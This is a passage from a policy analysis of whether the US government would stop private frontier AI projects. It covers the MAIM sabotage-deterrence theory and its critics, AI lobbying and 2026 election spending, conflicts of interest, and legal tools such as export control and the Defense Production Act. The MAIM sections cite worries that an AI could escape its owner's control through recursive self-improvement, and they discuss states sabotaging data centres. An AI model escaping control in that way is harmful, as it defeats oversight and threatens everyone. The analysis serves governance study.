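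These statements are strong evidence of what the government wanted that autumn, but weaker evidence of what it would do if it became frightened. The cadets and staff at West Point accepted that the danger was real and would still have let the project continue because of foreign rivals. Trump dismisses the danger, so in the model he puts D below B and would not stop the project even if China had no chance of building the AI. A serious accident could change his mind about D. It would be less likely to sway people who accept the West Point argument, unless it also made them think China would stop.

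Clayton seems to take the danger more seriously than Trump does. He has said that when something is both an opportunity and a threat, "you better get your arms around it", which suggests steering or seizing the technology more than banning it. His force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. It will also review how the government learns of breaches and other AI incidents.

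David Sacks, the President's former AI adviser, wrote that he would support companies that slowed down because their unreleased models frightened them, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He accepts that a company might have good reason to stop, but doesn't want the government to make that decision for it.

The armed forces also have a practical reason to keep the companies in business, which is that they buy from them. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The next year it quarreled with Anthropic because it wanted fewer limits on military use. The Super Intelligence Force's leaders include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. An army that plans its operations around a company's model would suffer an immediate loss if the government closed the company, while the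 harm from a future superintelligence is uncertain.

But a military that buys today's models might still try to stop a company from building one that could defeat it. The contracts show that officials already consider B substantial, but they provide little evidence of how D would compare once an AI could threaten the state.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A foreign government has reason to stop the project even if the home government wants it to succeed. If an American company builds transformative AI first, for example, China suffers much of the loss and may get little of the benefit.

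In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) base their theory of mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, on this interest. They argue that powerful states will threaten to sabotage a rival's project, or actually do so, to keep the rival from turning a lead in AI into lasting dominance. If every leading state knows this, none can expect to finish a superintelligence alone, and the threat deters them all from trying.

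Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state that alone had superhuman AI scientists might invent weapons that overcame other countries' nuclear deterrents. Its rivals could not rely on its promises to use the AI peacefully, since nobody could enforce them afterwards. They would also fear that the AI might escape its owner's control, which would threaten friends and enemies alike. Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people.

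The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War. But under nuclear deterrence a state threatens to punish an attack after it happens, while under MAIM it threatens to disable a project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme.

Under the theory, a state could begin with spying and covert interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unconnected with AI. Starting with the mildest measures gives the other side a chance to back down and shows how seriously the threatening state takes the matter.

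The threat works only if the rival can see the project, can damage it badly enough to matter, and can convince the other government that it would do so. Hendrycks and Khoja think today's frontier projects are easy enough to see and to damage, because their data centres are conspicuous, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes much the same situation under the name "Threat of Sabotage" and says it may be the default if sabotage is easy enough. It also says that states might restrain their own AI projects to avoid provoking an attack. In that case, a foreign threat would indirectly cause suppression at home.

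The threat adds a term to the earlier inequality. If X is the harm that the home country expects from sabotage and escalation if the project continues, stopping is better when pL < D − B + X. With the starting values and an X of 15, the threshold for p rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds that a China worried enough to attack would probably also agree to limit its own AI, which would lower p. The US government might then stop a company it would otherwise protect.

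### The critics of MAIM

Some critics doubt that a superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that AI might improve without sudden jumps, that China was only about six months behind when they wrote, and that it could probably steal an American model. If the gap stays small, China has no reason to risk a war. A commenter who defends the paper they criticize agrees that the gap matters more than the absolute level of capability, but argues that when AI research speeds up, a lead of a few months can become a huge lead in capability. The commenter also suggests counting the theft of a rival's model as sabotage, because it narrows the gap.

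Others doubt that rivals could see enough of each other's AI work to judge when to act. AI Frontiers' guest commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that American spies might see China stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence, or might miss a new method that needs few chips. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a strong model that cost much less than its American rivals, and senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They hope that the threat of sabotage will push states to allow inspections.

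That reply is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a policy, but it doesn't solve the problem of detecting the project. False alarms affect the prediction that states will sabotage AI projects differently, because a government that mistakes harmless data centres for dangerous ones would sabotage more projects than the theory recommends, and these could include a private company's. A government that misses signs of a dangerous project would sabotage fewer.

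Even with good intelligence, a rival state would still have to decide when to act. An American company could improve its AI a little every month without taking any step that obviously justified an attack, which critics call "salami slicing". MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that the start of fully automated AI research is about the latest point at which a state could react, because a decisive weapon might follow very soon after. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence does not need an exact line. For example, no rival has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though nobody knows exactly how America would respond.

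The power grid example also supports the critics. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 review of American nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If vague American threats deter attacks on the grid, they might also deter China from attacking a data centre. Chinese leaders could prefer to risk American domination later than to risk an immediate nuclear war.

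MIRI's most damaging criticism is that sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it. Developers keep earlier versions of a model and can restore them after an attack. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the exercises the essay draws on, players acting as the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI, but both sides kept working at a slower pace. There were only a few of these exercises, and real governments may behave differently.

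If sabotage only delays a project, a determined government may accept the delay and go on. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a government loses about as much by giving in to the threat as by suffering the attack, since it loses its AI programme either way. It might therefore as well keep going and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop the project. The racing state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and the early, milder measures would show it how much further its rivals might go. They don't believe that a state would race regardless of the consequences if it expected this response.

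The reply is stronger if X includes wider hostilities, since a country at war loses far more than its AI programme. But MIRI warns that such a threat is much more dangerous and may be harder to believe.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, tried to put numbers on the dispute. He reduced the prediction to three claims and gave his own probability for each, assuming that the claims before it were true:

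| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence | about 70% |
| China then takes measures that delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying the three gives about 25%. These are one researcher's judgements, but that researcher had co-written a sceptical essay on the theory, so a one-in-four chance is a notable concession. Much depends on how fast AI improves, because China may not notice in time if progress is too fast, and the United States may never gain a decisive lead if it is too slow. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

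MIRI asked in April 2025 why states, beyond restricting exports, were not already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects. Defenders of the theory can answer that no project had yet come close enough to superintelligence to alarm a rival. If so, the theory has not yet faced a real test. Other researchers are looking for less dangerous ways to keep the peace. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

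### Would sabotage reach a private builder?

A frontier company fits the theory fairly well, because its data centres are large and a foreign government can press Washington to restrain it. But the theory treats countries as single decision-makers, and Delaney acknowledges that private companies make many of the important decisions in the United States. He expects the government to take a more active role if China interferes with them. The government might order the companies to slow down, or it might move their work to sites under military guard, which would be closer to seizing the companies than to stopping them.

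MIRI also suggests that, because private firms lead the development of AI, officials may let them continue for fear that any intervention would hurt the country's chance of winning. This is close to the West Point argument, applied to private firms.

MAIM works much less well against a small private group. A foreign government might not know that the group exists, and if it sabotaged a few racks of computers, the group could easily replace them. The foreign government could threaten the group's home government, but officials there cannot stop a project they have not found. The group itself might not care about threats against its country. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang address dangerous private actors in a separate part of their strategy, which tries to keep the necessary chips and models away from them.

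The foreign government would still have a motive to act if it found the group. It might warn the home government, or it might attack people rather than buildings, as when unknown killers murdered the weapons designer Gerald Bull. It could also copy the group's work, which would probably be easy if a few dozen people with little money were guarding it. It could then use the copy to build the AI itself, and might no longer want to tell anyone else that the group existed.

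## Would money and private interests keep officials from acting?

Officials may have private reasons to leave a project alone even when their government has good reason to stop it. They might own shares in the company, hope to work there, or need its executives' money at the next election. Much of the influence that AI companies have in Washington is ordinary, lawful politics. Sceptics of state intervention often call all of this corruption, but corruption means using public office for private gain.

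| Private interest | How it could hold officials back | American federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery | The builder pays an official to leave the project alone | A crime for the giver and the taker |
| Officials' own holdings | An official loses money if the government stops the company | Executive-branch officials commit a crime if they take part in a decision that affects their own finances, unless they have a waiver or exemption. This law does not cover the President, the Vice President or members of Congress |
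| The hope of a later job | An official goes easy on a possible employer | Hoping is lawful, but executive-branch officials who are negotiating for a job must stay out of decisions about that employer |
| Campaign money | Politicians avoid angering people who could fund them or their opponents | Lawful within limits, but a donation given in exchange for an official act is a bribe |
| Lobbying | Company representatives persuade officials, often by supplying the facts | Lawful, though lobbyists must register and report |
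| Regulatory capture | A public body comes to serve the industry it oversees | Not a crime in itself |

Companies have to report much of their lawful influence, so it is far easier to measure than bribery. A lack of public evidence of bribery is only weak evidence that it isn't happening.

### Why a few firms can beat the public

The economist George Stigler gave the classic argument for expecting industries to capture their regulators in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, not to protect the public as many people assumed, and give politicians votes, money and other help in return. He thought industries wanted four things from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new competitors, control over substitute products, and fixed prices. As an example of control over entry, he cited the Civil Aeronautics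 Board, which had not allowed a single new major airline to start since its creation in 1938.

Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why the public doesn't just outvote the industry. Suppose a rule would cost each of five AI companies $10 billion and would be worth $300 to each of 330 million Americans. The public would gain $99 billion and the companies would lose $50 billion, so the rule looks worthwhile. Now suppose a $20 million lobbying campaign would raise the chance of blocking the rule by one percentage point. That is worth $100 million to a single company, so it would pay for the whole campaign itself. If a citizen gave $100 to an equally effective campaign for the rule, the donation would raise the rule's chances by about 0.000005 percentage points, which is worth a small fraction of a cent to that citizen. Most people will therefore leave the work to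 others, even if they want the rule.

Both theories fit the frontier companies well, since there are few of them and each has an enormous amount at stake. However, Stigler and Olson mostly had in mind industries that could overcharge people. If officials believed that a company was about to overthrow the government, they would have a large personal stake in stopping it.

An official who thinks only of themselves will leave a project alone while the company's favours are worth more to them than their expected loss from a disaster they could have prevented. If the favours are worth $1 million and the disaster would cost them the equivalent of $20 million, they will act once they think its probability is above 5%. Private interest therefore protects the company best while the danger looks remote. But lobbyists can also persuade officials that the danger is imaginary, which costs much less than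 compensating them for a danger they believe in.

### What the companies spend on lobbying

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million in fees for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google the biggest spenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

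The specialised AI companies spend less on lobbying than the older technology giants, but their spending is growing quickly. Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025 (Quartz, 2026). In the third quarter, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each. Those figures add up to $5.79 million, but the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight put the total at about $7.5 million in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference to Nvidia using a different accounting method from the other two. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

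These sums show how much access the companies want, but Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) warns that declared spending cannot show that a company changed any decision, or even which side of a bill it was on. Anthropic's lobbyists, for example, worked on export controls and AI safety standards, and the company has asked for stricter rules on both. Its spending is counted in the same total as that of companies that want less regulation.

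### The 2026 elections

American companies and individuals can give unlimited sums to super PACs, which campaign for or against candidates without coordinating with them. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light federal regulation that would override stricter state laws. It modelled itself on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. According to an article on Rep. Lieu's office website, Fairshake spent $200 million on the 2024 elections, and a major cryptocurrency bill then became law. This doesn't prove that the spending caused the law, but AI investors evidently found the example encouraging.

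Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its official filing for August to December 2025, lists $50.3 million in receipts. Half came from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz through their firm, and almost all the rest came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. The network had raised $80.8 million by late November 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker of political money. This was well short of the $140 million in commitments it had announced.

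The other network, Public First, supports stricter regulation and is also backed by an AI company. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's parent organisation, a non-profit that does not have to name its donors. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred its money from being spent on elections, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the elections, compared with at least $54 million by Leading the Future. Citation Needed counts only $37.3 million in direct campaign spending by Leading the Future. The $54 million figure probably includes other items, such as the $2 million the group spent on the race for governor of Florida.

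The side that wanted regulation had at least as much to spend on these elections, which undermines an AI safety campaigner's complaint to POGO in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York where Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, was running for Congress. Leading the Future's network spent about $8.3 million against him and Public First's spent about $15 million for him, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. He lost by 39% to 35%. Leading the Future's network could claim to have punished a politician for regulating AI, which may frighten other politicians, but it was outspent, and it is hard to know how much its money mattered.

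The victory also had other drawbacks. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million, NDTV Profit reports. As voters grew angrier about data centres and jobs, both networks became more cautious. A few days before the general election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to close races in that election.

In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported won, with two races still undecided. Public First supported 17 candidates, and 10 won. Leading the Future's win rate makes it look more influential than it was, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. It spent over $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost her Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina. The governor it helped to elect in Florida came out in favour of state AI regulation. In an exit poll,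 two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and a former Biden adviser told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear those voters more than the industry's money.

From Olson's argument, one would expect the public to stay quieter than this. But the companies can prevent a ban without a friendly Congress. A bill has to pass the House, win 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and avoid a veto, so they only have to stop it at one of these stages. Their money is therefore much more useful for blocking a new law than for blocking an emergency order by a frightened President. To prevent such an order, a company would have to persuade the President or those close to him, and its executives can often do that without a lobbyist.

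### Allegations and conflicts of interest

A 2026 complaint to the Federal Election Commission alleged that AI super PACs had hidden payments. Bloomberg (2026) reported that the committees denied wrongdoing and said they had followed campaign finance law. Anyone can file such a complaint, so the filing alone does not show that the allegation is true.

The dispute over David Sacks is better documented. He remained a venture capitalist while he advised President Trump on AI, and in 2025 the White House gave him ethics waivers so he could work on policy that might affect his remaining investments. That November the *New York Times* reported that he had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them tied to AI, and argued that his policies helped him and his friends. His spokeswoman called the story of a conflict false and said that he had followed the ethics rules and that government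 service had cost him money.

The waivers and investments are documented, but they do not show that Sacks chose a policy for profit. He had praised free markets long before he took the job, and he might have given the same advice without the investments. The case is better evidence of whom governments appoint. An administration that wants advisers who understand AI will often find them among people who have invested in it, and those people may sincerely believe that stopping it would be a mistake.

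Sacks also supported Innovation Council Action, which planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to back, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). A White House adviser was thus helping to pressure legislators, so not all the influence on the state came from companies.

### If the government owned shares

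In 2026 politicians of both parties proposed giving the government a financial interest in AI companies. On 5 June Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), Sam Altman had suggested the idea to the administration in early 2025, and under the plan OpenAI would donate its shares to a public fund. Anthropic was not in talks about a stake.

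Bernie Sanders' American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June, would go much further. It would impose a one-time tax of 50% on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Fortune (2026) puts the threshold at $200 million in annual sales. Seven commissioners, nominated by the President from a list supplied by Congress and confirmed by the Senate, would use the shares' votes to block harmful decisions (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI work. Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion and wants it to start by paying out 5% a year, or about $1,000 per American.

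Supporters see the shares as a means of control. A government with half the votes could learn what a company was building and stop it without having to prove in court that the model was dangerous. Sanders says that the public "must have the ability to slow it down". Critics quoted by The Center Square expect companies to move abroad. Adam Thierer argues in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches deserve support.

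A government that owns shares in an AI company loses money if the company closes, which is the stronger objection to expecting the state to stop dangerous AI. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) calls a small state holding "political insurance" for the company. He argues that a government with a stake may be less willing to investigate the company or enforce competition law against it, and that giving up a few per cent may cost the company less than strict regulation would.

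How much this matters depends on the size of the holding. The 5% stake that OpenAI considered offering was worth roughly two days of federal spending, and losing that would hardly deter a government that truly feared the company. A 5% stake also brings few votes, so it would give the government little extra power to stop the company. Sanders's fund would be worth about a year of federal spending, and every voter would receive a cheque from it. The commissioners could stop a company, but doing so would cut their fellow citizens' income, and politicians who supported them would have to explain this at the next election.

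Shares could also strengthen the race argument by leading officials to give AI's benefits more weight, even though the shares don't make AI more beneficial to the country. In the race model's starting example, if officials count the project's benefit as 25 instead of 20, stopping it is better only if the rival's chance of success is below 0.1, rather than 0.2.

Kalash proposes separating the money from the officials who regulate AI. An independent fund would hold the shares, with few or no voting rights, while regulators and courts would keep their full powers. This would reduce the conflict of interest, though less so for elected politicians, who would still want the fund to grow. It would also give up the control that makes Sanders's plan attractive to people who want to slow AI down.

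### When a rival wants the state to act

Private interests can also push a government to intervene. Stigler pointed out that butter producers want to suppress margarine, and American dairy farmers persuaded Congress to tax it in 1886. An AI company could ask the state to restrain a competitor, or support rules that the competitor would find harder to meet. A government that owned shares in OpenAI but not in Anthropic would have a financial reason to favor OpenAI.

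The rival super PACs show that AI donors do not all want the same policy. Public First's donors may support regulation because they fear the technology, because they expect stricter rules to hurt competitors more, or both. Either motive could have the same effect on a legislator. Individual executives can also prompt officials to act, as Amazon's chief executive reportedly did by raising concerns before the government's order of June 2026. Elon Musk, who runs a frontier company, put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections, several times as much as both AI networks combined. A donor who gives that much could ask officials to protect his own company or to act against another.

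A frontier AI company might welcome an order that shuts down its strongest competitor, but not a general ban that shuts down its own lab too. Private interests are therefore much more likely to lead governments to shut down particular companies than to end all private work on transformative AI.

Selective suppression would most obviously target a small newcomer. Large companies can afford licences, audits and lawyers, and Stigler's theory predicts that they will support rules that keep others out. Andreessen and Horowitz say they feared this when they met the Biden administration. A small group that never pays a lobbyist may still benefit from their spending, because it won't need a licence if they defeat a licensing law.

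### What official tolerance can hide

A small secret group can't lobby for itself without revealing that it exists. If officials find it, it would have to bribe them or hope that they don't care. Official tolerance can protect a dangerous trade for a long time, as it did for the network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan.

Khan worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He copied centrifuge designs and supplier lists, returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975, and soon ran the laboratory that enriched uranium for the country's bomb. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan in 1975, and again in 1986, because it wanted to follow him.

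Around 1987, Khan's network began to sell centrifuge technology to Iran. It later supplied North Korea and Libya, and Libya also received a bomb design. The network used middlemen in Dubai and Europe and a factory in Malaysia, whose owners said they had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. American and British intelligence had penetrated the network by about 2000 but kept watching to learn more. In October 2003, the authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Khan confessed on television the following February, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

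The sales had lasted about 16 years. Khan said in his confession that he had acted without the government's permission, but he later withdrew that claim. How much Pakistan's leaders knew is still disputed. In 2011 the *Washington Post* published a letter, supplied by Khan, that appeared to describe North Korean payments of more than $3 million to Pakistani military officers. The officers denied taking money, and Pakistani officials called the letter a forgery.

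Bribery may explain part of this tolerance, but other reasons would have been enough to explain it. Khan was a national hero whose laboratory was too secret for ordinary auditors to inspect. The United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan during the 1980s, so it had reason not to press Pakistan too hard. Officials in other countries had little reason to look closely at a shipment of machined aluminium.

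A small AI group would lack most of these advantages. Khan was protected because he had given his country a bomb, but an obscure team has nothing to offer until its system works, and officials might then prefer to take it over. The group has little money for bribes, and any official it approached could report the project, demand more money or sell the secret to someone else. The group would be much better off if officials never heard of it, because it would then have no need to bribe them.

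## Does a government have the legal power to stop a private project?

Officials need legal authority to stop a project. American law gives the President wide powers over the economy, but Congress created most of them to keep technology from foreigners, to supply the armed forces or to punish hostile states. To stop a private group from training a model in the United States, officials would have to adapt one of these powers.

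### No licence to train

As of early December 2026, no federal law required anyone to get permission before training an AI model. California's frontier safety law makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't make them wait for approval.

Several US bills would let the government stop a project. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier developer's work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover development and internal use as well as release. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but only when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. Senate negotiators also drafted a provision that would let the government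 block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

None of these had become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes the FRONTIER Act's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, calling the process "frustratingly slow". By December his Democratic partner, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might go on without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but President Trump can veto what they pass.

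### Export control

Export control is the quickest tool. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (*Title 50—War and National Defense*, 2021) covers sending technology abroad and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call such a release a deemed export. A foreign person is anyone who is not a U.S. citizen, permanent resident or protected person such as a refugee.

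The Commerce Department can require a single company to get a licence by sending it an "is informed" letter. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. Commerce had sent these letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It first used one to restrict an AI model in June 2026, when it wrote to Anthropic.

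Challenging a letter in court is hard. The U.S. Code exempts export-control decisions from the general law that lets judges strike down arbitrary official decisions, so a company would have to argue that officials had exceeded their powers under the statute or violated the Constitution.

It would have some good arguments. The Act controls the movement of technology, not its creation. The Commerce Department can forbid Americans from helping with a few activities, such as making nuclear or biological weapons, but training an AI model is not one of them. A company that employs only citizens and keeps its model in the United States does not export anything.

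It is also unclear whether letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user receives answers but never the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of the model's technology. The essay compares the model to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), which defines deemed exports, excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could reply that a model's answers are enough for foreign companies to copy its abilities through distillation. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export control to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it.

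The weights themselves fit the law better. But if Commerce controlled only the weights, the rule would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that these employees could include the people best able to fix the problem that alarmed the government.

The letter to Anthropic relied partly on a section of the Act about emerging technologies. That section bars Commerce from controlling anything that another law exempts as "informational materials", such as books and films. The text of the Act therefore includes the exemption, although Harvard Law Review treats it as a limit on emergency economic powers that the export regulations lack. The exemption has its own exceptions, so it may not protect a model. Anthropic chose to cooperate, so it never put any of these arguments to a judge, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

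### The Defense Production Act

Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to make companies produce things, not to stop them. The President can require a company to accept defence contracts and fill them before its other orders, and he can allocate materials and services. He only has to find that this is necessary or appropriate for national defence, and a company that receives such an order must obey at once. Wilful disobedience carries at most a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, which is lighter than the penalties for violating export controls.

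Presidents interpret "national defence" broadly. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) criticises administrations of both parties for turning the law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. President Trump used it in June 2026 to get arms makers to coordinate their production (CBS News, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*). That October, his administration used it to increase petrol and diesel output. President Biden had based his 2023 reporting rules for AI developers on the same law.

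To stop an AI project with this law, officials would have to take away something the project needs, most likely its chips. The law sets stricter conditions for controlling the general civilian market in a material. The President must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the military cannot otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting normal supply. Advanced chips might well qualify. It is much less certain that the law lets officials make a company rewrite its software, since they have mostly used it for physical goods.

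### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President block transactions and freeze property in which a foreigner has an interest. He must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes mostly from abroad. His orders can take effect as soon as he signs them. The Treasury has used the Act to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia.

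These powers give the President little basis for acting against a purely American project. He would have more basis for acting against a frontier company with foreign investors, but he would still need to explain what foreign threat he was answering. The exemption for informational materials is another obstacle. Federal judges relied partly on it in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. According to the Harvard Law Review, these powers are an even weaker basis than export control for cutting off access to a model.

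### Patents and government contracts

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive patent applications to defence agencies. If an agency objects to publication, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts a year, and officials can renew it repeatedly. Around 6,000 orders were in force at the end of fiscal year 2022, according to figures the office gave the Federation of American Scientists. Some orders bind private inventors who never took government money.

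But the government can impose a secrecy order only after an inventor applies for a patent. AI companies usually keep their training methods as trade secrets, and a hidden group would have no reason to apply. A secrecy order also forbids disclosing the invention, not working on it, so the inventor could keep building in private.

The Pentagon has a separate power to exclude a supplier from contracts for sensitive military systems if it thinks an adversary could use the supplier's products for sabotage or spying. It must find in writing that no milder measure would work, and tell Congress. A company designated this way can lose a lot of business, because military contractors may drop it too, but it can still train models and sell them to everyone else. Anthropic was under a supply-chain-risk designation in mid-June 2026, according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past*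 (2026), and had launched its most powerful models that month.

### Buying the company by force

The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property, including land, patents and shares, if it pays just compensation. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) gives the example of a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. The government could take all of them for $200 million, or take 51% for $102 million and appoint its own managers.

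Taking control of some AI companies might cost a government much less than their valuation, because they separate voting rights from claims on profits. Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Under its prospectus, a trust would hold one special share that lets it appoint most of the board, and a company belonging to the founders would hold another with 50.1% of the votes. Neither share would carry a claim on Anthropic's profits. A government that took both shares would control the company, and Porcaro thinks it might owe "well south of $1.4 trillion".

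He admits that the approach would be novel and that a court might be sceptical. Shareholders would sue, and engineers might leave. He also notes that the remaining shareholders would have a stronger claim to compensation if the government closed the company than if it ran the business much as before. The discount is therefore mainly useful to a government that wants to seize a company and keep it running. A government that took the two shares to shut Anthropic down might face claims for a large part of the $1.4 trillion.

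A ban could be cheaper, because the government might not have to compensate the owners. In 1887 the Supreme Court held that Kansas owed its brewers nothing after it outlawed beer, since the state was preventing a harm and had not taken their breweries for its own use. Later cases have made this rule less absolute, but a ban on dangerous AI would resemble the Kansas ban. Congress would have to pass it first.

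### What a court could strike down

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. It held that he could not take private property without authority from Congress or the Constitution, even in a war.

Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the case has become the usual test. He wrote that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its wishes. A letter that stays within the Export Control Reform Act would probably survive a legal challenge. The legality of an order to close an AI company because the President considered it dangerous would be uncertain at best, and Truman's defeat suggests that a court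 might block it.

Congress has authorised seizures before. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, which Congress let lapse in 1953. A section of the military draft law still lets the President take over a factory whose owner refuses to fill an order for the armed forces. The order must be for "articles or materials", so the government would have to persuade a court that an AI model is one of those. This power, too, would let the government use a project for the armed forces rather than stop it.

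Even an unlawful order can stop a project for a while. The Supreme Court decided the steel case very quickly, 55 days after the seizure, but the government still held the mills for most of that time. If officials needed only a few weeks to inspect a model or to get a bill through Congress, they might not mind losing in court later.

The First Amendment limits the government most when the government tries to prevent publication. Judges presume that an order against publishing something is unconstitutional, and appeals courts treated source code as speech in the encryption disputes of the 1990s. A group that wanted to publish a paper or a program could invoke this protection. It is less clear whether a model's weights are speech, since they are billions of numbers that no person reads. Training a model means running thousands of chips in a warehouse, which looks even less like speech, so the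 First Amendment probably gives it little protection.

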